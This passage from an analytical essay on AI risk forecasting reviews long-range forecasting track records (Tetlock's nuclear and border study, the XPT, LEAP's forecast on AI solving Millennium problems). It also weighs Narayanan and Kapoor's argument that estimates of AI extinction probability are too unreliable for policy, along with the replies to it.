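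A decision therefore needs only a rough weighting, as in the earlier choice between inspections and licensing. Officials should choose confinement whether they give Goertzel's model a 20% chance or an 80% chance.

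## How well long-range estimates have matched events

Officials comparing experts' models would like to know whose forecasts have come true before. Tetlock and colleagues compiled the most useful long-range record in world politics from forecasts made in 1988 and 1997.

### Twenty-five years of bombs and borders

In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list of 21. To count as a declared nuclear power, a government had to announce that it had nuclear weapons and carry out at least one verifiable test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, or through war or negotiation between neighbors. Four people in the 1988 group and 11 in the 1997 group specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine in the 1997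 group specialized in secession and border disputes.

Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, since nobody could name the American president 25 years ahead. They also left out easy questions, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb, by listing only plausible candidates. Of these, India and Pakistan became declared nuclear powers in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Both surveys asked about Pakistan and North Korea, so the three countries account for 5 of the 42 cases over 25 years, or 12%. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases (23%), including the breakup of Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

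Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and had to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to 0% than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, since answering 0% when the true chance is 4% adds only 0.0016 on average. But estimates of 4% and one in a million were both recorded as zero, so the study can't show whether anyone can estimate very small risks.

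The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better. It also shows what a forecaster would have scored by always predicting no change, or by assigning every case the frequency that was later observed. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so beating the second score is an achievement.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
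| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: true frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Nuclear weapons: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.097 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
| Borders: true frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

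On nuclear weapons, the specialists were better than the generalists mainly at telling likely cases from unlikely ones. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. The specialists also raised false alarms less often. When they put a country's chances above 50%, it failed to go nuclear 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

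Specialist knowledge made no significant difference to the accuracy of forecasts about border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of border changes is less developed than that of nuclear proliferation. Building a nuclear bomb takes engineering and a weapons program that outsiders can often detect, while no comparable principles govern when a province breaks away. In 1997 one participant wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested its first bomb nine years later.

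Errors grew with the length of the forecast on both subjects, and 2.5 times as fast for borders (0.005 a year compared with 0.002). Tetlock and colleagues extended these curves and found that after just over 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than saying 50% every time, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after 100. However, the curves rest on only three forecast lengths, and 50% is an easy standard to beat for rare events. A forecaster who always predicted no change would have beaten it on borders over 25 years.

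The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons is statistically significant across 126 combinations of country and horizon, but these combinations aren't independent. Only three countries went nuclear, two of them in the same year. To check whether easy cases explained the advantage, Tetlock and colleagues scored only those three countries, then added Iran, and then added Iraq, Syria and Libya. The specialists did better each time. The study therefore shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which several prominent skeptics had thought impossible. It doesn't show how many subjects can be forecast that far ahead.

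### Near misses and lucky escapes

Because history happened only once, a good score might reflect luck. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores as if plausible alternatives had happened. They thought Iran was the only country whose nuclear status could reasonably have turned out differently, so in the recalculation they counted it as a nuclear power from 2008.

Recoding an outcome as having happened favors forecasters who gave it a higher probability. If Iran were recoded as having the bomb, the score of a forecaster who gave that a 40% chance would worsen from 0.16 to 0.36, while the score of one who gave it 20% would worsen from 0.04 to 0.64. In the real data, this change slightly widened the specialists' lead over generalists, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Adding an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also got the bomb made everyone's scores much worse,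 but the specialists still led by 0.36. Recoding Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan as having seceded made border scores slightly worse and still left no significant gap between the groups.

In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others put it at 13% and 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists have the better average score (0.01 compared with 0.06). If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse score (0.85 compared with 0.73). The 25 years without a nuclear attack are weak evidence about who understood the danger, because even if the true risk had been 5% every year, there would have been a 28% chance of no attack (0.95²⁵ = 0.28).

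The specialists' record also doesn't help with the rest of the century, because the two groups nearly agree. The specialists put the chance of nuclear use within 100 years at 40%, and the others put it at 42%.

### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The XPT is a shorter test on more varied subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

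That parity hides large errors on particular subjects. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the average probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
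| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year, compared with median forecasts of 600,000 tons from experts and 320,000 from superforecasters. The experts also expected more technical change in AI than the superforecasters did, and there it made them more accurate. These opposite results may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The experts on the two subjects were mostly different people, so the pattern may reflect a general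 tendency among specialists to be optimistic about their own fields.

In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, and these methods do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but they were no better than extending the trend.

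These results do not help in choosing between the experts' 3% estimate for AI-caused extinction and the superforecasters' 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of each long-range risk. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

On the AI questions alone, the experts did better than the superforecasters, though by less than it seems. If the four results in the table were independent, the whole set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters' (0.2% compared with 0.003%). But much the same improvement in AI models lay behind all four, so they are closer to a single surprise, which the experts considered two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. The surprise was also about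 what AI can do, and the skeptics in the 22-person project on AI risk already expected it to become extremely capable, so faster progress affects when they expect that to happen more than how dangerous they think it will be.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. For one of them, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters a 1% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

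### A Millennium problem, fourteen years early

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP, the panel that began in 2025, for the chance that AI would solve another, or substantially assist in solving it, by 2040. The median expert gave 60%, but a quarter gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%.

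About a year later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI's announcement *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal AI system that the equations describing fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company also released a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had set the system to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems a week earlier, with as many as 10,000 copies running at once. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company hadn't expected it to solve any of them.

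Ten weeks later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's AI model Claude, as Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the result. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Claude's contribution would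 therefore probably have counted as substantial assistance even if the September result hadn't already met the condition.

A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 when the event happens, 30% scores 0.49 and 81% scores 0.04. The event alone is not evidence that 60% was too low, because a calibrated forecaster expects six in ten such events to happen. The timing, however, should surprise the median expert. If the 60% was spread evenly over 15 years, the chance was about 6% a year, and a forecast of 30% would imply little more than 2% a year. Most panelists probably expected AI to improve over the period, so their implied chance for the first year would be even lower.

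### One surprise or many

If an event happens after a panel gave it a 6% chance, that alone can't establish that the panel is badly calibrated. Calibration can only be judged across many forecasts, and about one in seventeen of a perfectly calibrated panel's 6% events will happen. People also notice the forecasts that fail spectacularly, and a panel that has answered a hundred questions will almost certainly have a few embarrassing ones for critics to choose from.

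Forecasts that something will happen "by 2040" are also easy to misjudge early, because until 2040 they can resolve only as yes. Suppose a panel gives each of 100 events a 60% chance of happening within 15 years, and the yearly chance stays constant for events that haven't happened yet. If the panel is right, about six will have happened after one year, and none will have definitely failed. The panel should be scored by comparing the number of events that have happened with the six it expected by then. Comparing its 60% forecast with the 100% success rate among resolved questions would wrongly make it look far too cautious. Many of LEAP's other main forecasts, such as those for electricity use and the share of taxi rides in driverless cars, are for conditions in 2030 or 2040, so they can't be scored early.

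A run of errors in one direction is stronger evidence of poor calibration than a single error, provided the questions are largely independent. If a panel's medians are well calibrated, the truth should be above the median about half the time, so the chance that it is above the median on all ten of ten independent questions is 1 in 1,024. Questions about AI are rarely independent, however. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the formula used earlier for correlated experts shows that ten questions are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones, and a run of ten errors is barely more surprising than one.

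Surprises are more informative when they come one after another, with time to adjust in between. As in the conditional trees, a forecaster's possible later estimates must average out to today's. A forecaster whose estimate was too low should therefore adjust enough that the next one is as likely to be too high as too low.

By this standard, forecasters have probably been too cautious about what AI can do. The XPT's participants underestimated it in 2022. AI also matched top virologists at troubleshooting experiments years earlier than most participants in the biorisk survey had expected. Forecasters underestimated AI again on the Millennium problems. Because the forecasters were partly different people, these cases don't show clearly whether anyone learned from the earlier surprises, but three misses in the same direction over four years are hard to attribute to chance.

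The pattern doesn't extend to the effects of people using AI. In the laboratory trial with novices, forecasters expected AI to raise the success rate, but it made no detectable difference. Estimates of whether AI will leave people better off depend on such effects at least as much as on test scores. Energy forecasts also had mixed results. Solar power turned out cheaper than experts expected, while hydrogen was more expensive than forecast in the XPT.

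A run of errors in the same direction can also end. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) examined 95 predictions, going back to the 1950s, of when machines would match human intelligence. The most common prediction, whatever year it was made, was that this was 15 to 25 years away. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from those that had already failed. Someone who concluded from this in 2012 that AI always arrives later than people think, and pushed every date back, would have done even worse than the XPT's participants did ten years later.

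### Scoring the path not taken

None of these forecasts was conditional on a policy. Forecasts of what a policy would achieve are much harder to score, because governments either adopt the policy or don't, and only the forecast for the choice they make can be checked.

If conditional forecasts are scored only when their conditions come true, people have little reason to be careful about forecasts with unlikely conditions. Suppose a treaty has a 5% chance of adoption, and an advocate believes it would give a 60% chance of success but says 80%. The exaggeration adds (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 to the advocate's expected Brier score if governments adopt the treaty and nothing otherwise, so the average penalty is only 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002.

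Even a large sample of adopted policies wouldn't solve the problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 worlds, the chance of a good outcome was 67% if governments adopted the safety policy and 77.5% if someone imposed it. A forecaster who correctly gave 77.5% as the interventional probability would have an average Brier score of 0.232 across the worlds where governments adopted the policy. One who said 67% would get a better score, 0.221, even though 67% is not the interventional probability.

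The best remedy, where possible, is an experiment. The laboratory trial randomly assigned novices to work with or without AI, so researchers could compare the forecast effect directly with the measured one. Companies could test many safeguards the same way, by giving them to some users and not others. Nobody can run a randomized trial of an arms-control treaty, however, and success at forecasting small experiments may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting large reforms.

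Researchers can also score the steps in an argument separately. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. The first gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The second puts these chances at 90% and 20%. Both therefore put the overall chance at 18%. The regime did survive and get the bomb, so both score 0.67 on the overall question, where lower is better. Scored separately, the first forecaster gets a poor 0.64 on survival and an excellent 0.01 on the bomb, and the second gets the reverse. A government could use the separate scores to decide which forecaster to consult about whether sanctions would stop a surviving regime from building a bomb.

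Tetlock and colleagues also suggest that forecasters practice on computer simulations of battles or markets. Running a simulation thousands of times with and without a policy shows the policy's true effect in the simulated world and gives forecasters quick feedback. Whether the skill transfers depends on how closely the simulation resembles reality, and nobody knows how to build a realistic one for advanced AI.

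They mainly propose that opposing camps design studies together and commit in advance to changing their minds based on the results. For example, skeptics about long-range forecasting might give a 10% chance that experts will outperform others by more than 0.3 standard deviations on questions over 25 years ahead, while optimists give it 50%. That result would multiply the odds in favor of the optimists' view by five. Such an agreement can't show what would have happened under another policy, but it makes the evidence harder for either side to explain away.

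### Are extinction estimates too unreliable for policy?

The political scientists' best results came from subjects with a known mechanism, visible warning signs and some history. AI-caused extinction largely lacks all three. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should therefore ignore estimates of its probability. They don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts.

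They argue that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability must be able to justify it to a skeptic. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability only by pointing to past frequencies, deriving it from a theory, or relying on personal judgment backed by a good track record. They argue that all three methods fail for AI-caused extinction.

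An insurer's estimate for a driver might change by 20% depending on which past accidents it uses, which is accurate enough for setting a price. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons don't help with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people could control it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk, but only from today's technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and that forecasters can do well on events that seem unprecedented, such as a country leaving the euro. But they argue that extinction is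 much more unusual than such events, and nothing in the 25-year study contradicts this.

Theory works for estimating asteroid risk because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, some researchers have estimated when computers will match the human brain's processing power, but these estimates rest on much weaker assumptions and don't address loss of control. Models such as the one by Baum and colleagues, which splits the risk into separate failures, make the assumptions explicit but don't provide evidence for them.

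The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. After months of discussion in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster. Disagreement this wide means that most of the estimates must be badly wrong, but it doesn't justify a government treating the risk as zero. The range is also useful evidence of how little anyone knows.

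### Can a track record reveal exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past performance can't validate these estimates. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. This barely changes their average scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

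These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions and the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Luck on the 99% of questions where both would be honest therefore hides the difference between them on the other 1%. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. A large tournament on rare events could manage that, and it would show who exaggerates small risks in general. But a forecaster who is good at estimating the risk of plane crashes may not be good at estimating the risk of extinction, so the lack of events comparable to extinction is a more serious obstacle than the number of questions needed.

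Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect exaggerated estimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. Combining their estimates won't remove a bias they share. Scoring rules may also inflate estimates, since the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens, which could lead uncertain forecasters to give estimates nearer the top of their range.

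The point about scoring is weaker than it looks. Under any proper scoring rule, the best answer is the average of the probabilities a person finds credible. Someone equally torn between 0.01% and 1% should say 0.505%, which is about fifty times the lower figure but is the probability their beliefs imply. The point about selection is stronger, though nobody has measured the bias. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Someone who sees AI development as a danger that companies impose on everyone else would place that burden on the companies. Better forecasts wouldn't settle this political disagreement.

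In the XPT's later results, superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall, and the experts were more accurate on AI. This undercuts one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They wrote that anyone who does use the estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because experts in a subject tend to forecast less well than trained generalists.

### What a government should do instead

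Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments use forecasts of milestones that people can check, such as AI's effects on jobs. They also worry about how officials interpret small probabilities. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own 15% estimate for an AI catastrophe as optimistic, but Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for an estimate about a thousand times lower. They conclude that vague fears are turned into precise numbers for policymakers, who then interpret the numbers as vague fears again.

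Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that assigning probabilities even to rare and distant events can be useful for policy. She argues that stating beliefs as probabilities lets people track who has been right about AI progress, and that it complements scenario planning and other methods that don't use numbers. The XPT supports her point about tracking, since without its numerical forecasts nobody could tell how far either group had underestimated AI. It gives less support to using long-range estimates, because accuracy on the resolved questions wasn't correlated with any particular view of extinction risk.

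A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that it is unclear how much preventive effort is assumed in a probability of doom, which is a problem for both sides. For asteroids, the natural baseline is that nobody intervenes. For climate change, it is that nobody cuts emissions for the climate's sake. AI has no such baseline, because a company that wants to sell a reliable product has to make it controllable, so some safety work happens anyway. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, but that follows only for estimates that don't specify the effort they assume.

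Another reader objected that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader would add that policies should also do some good if the risk is high. Some measures may meet both conditions, but a long halt to AI development would sacrifice a great deal if the risk is negligible, and doing nothing would be disastrous if it is high.
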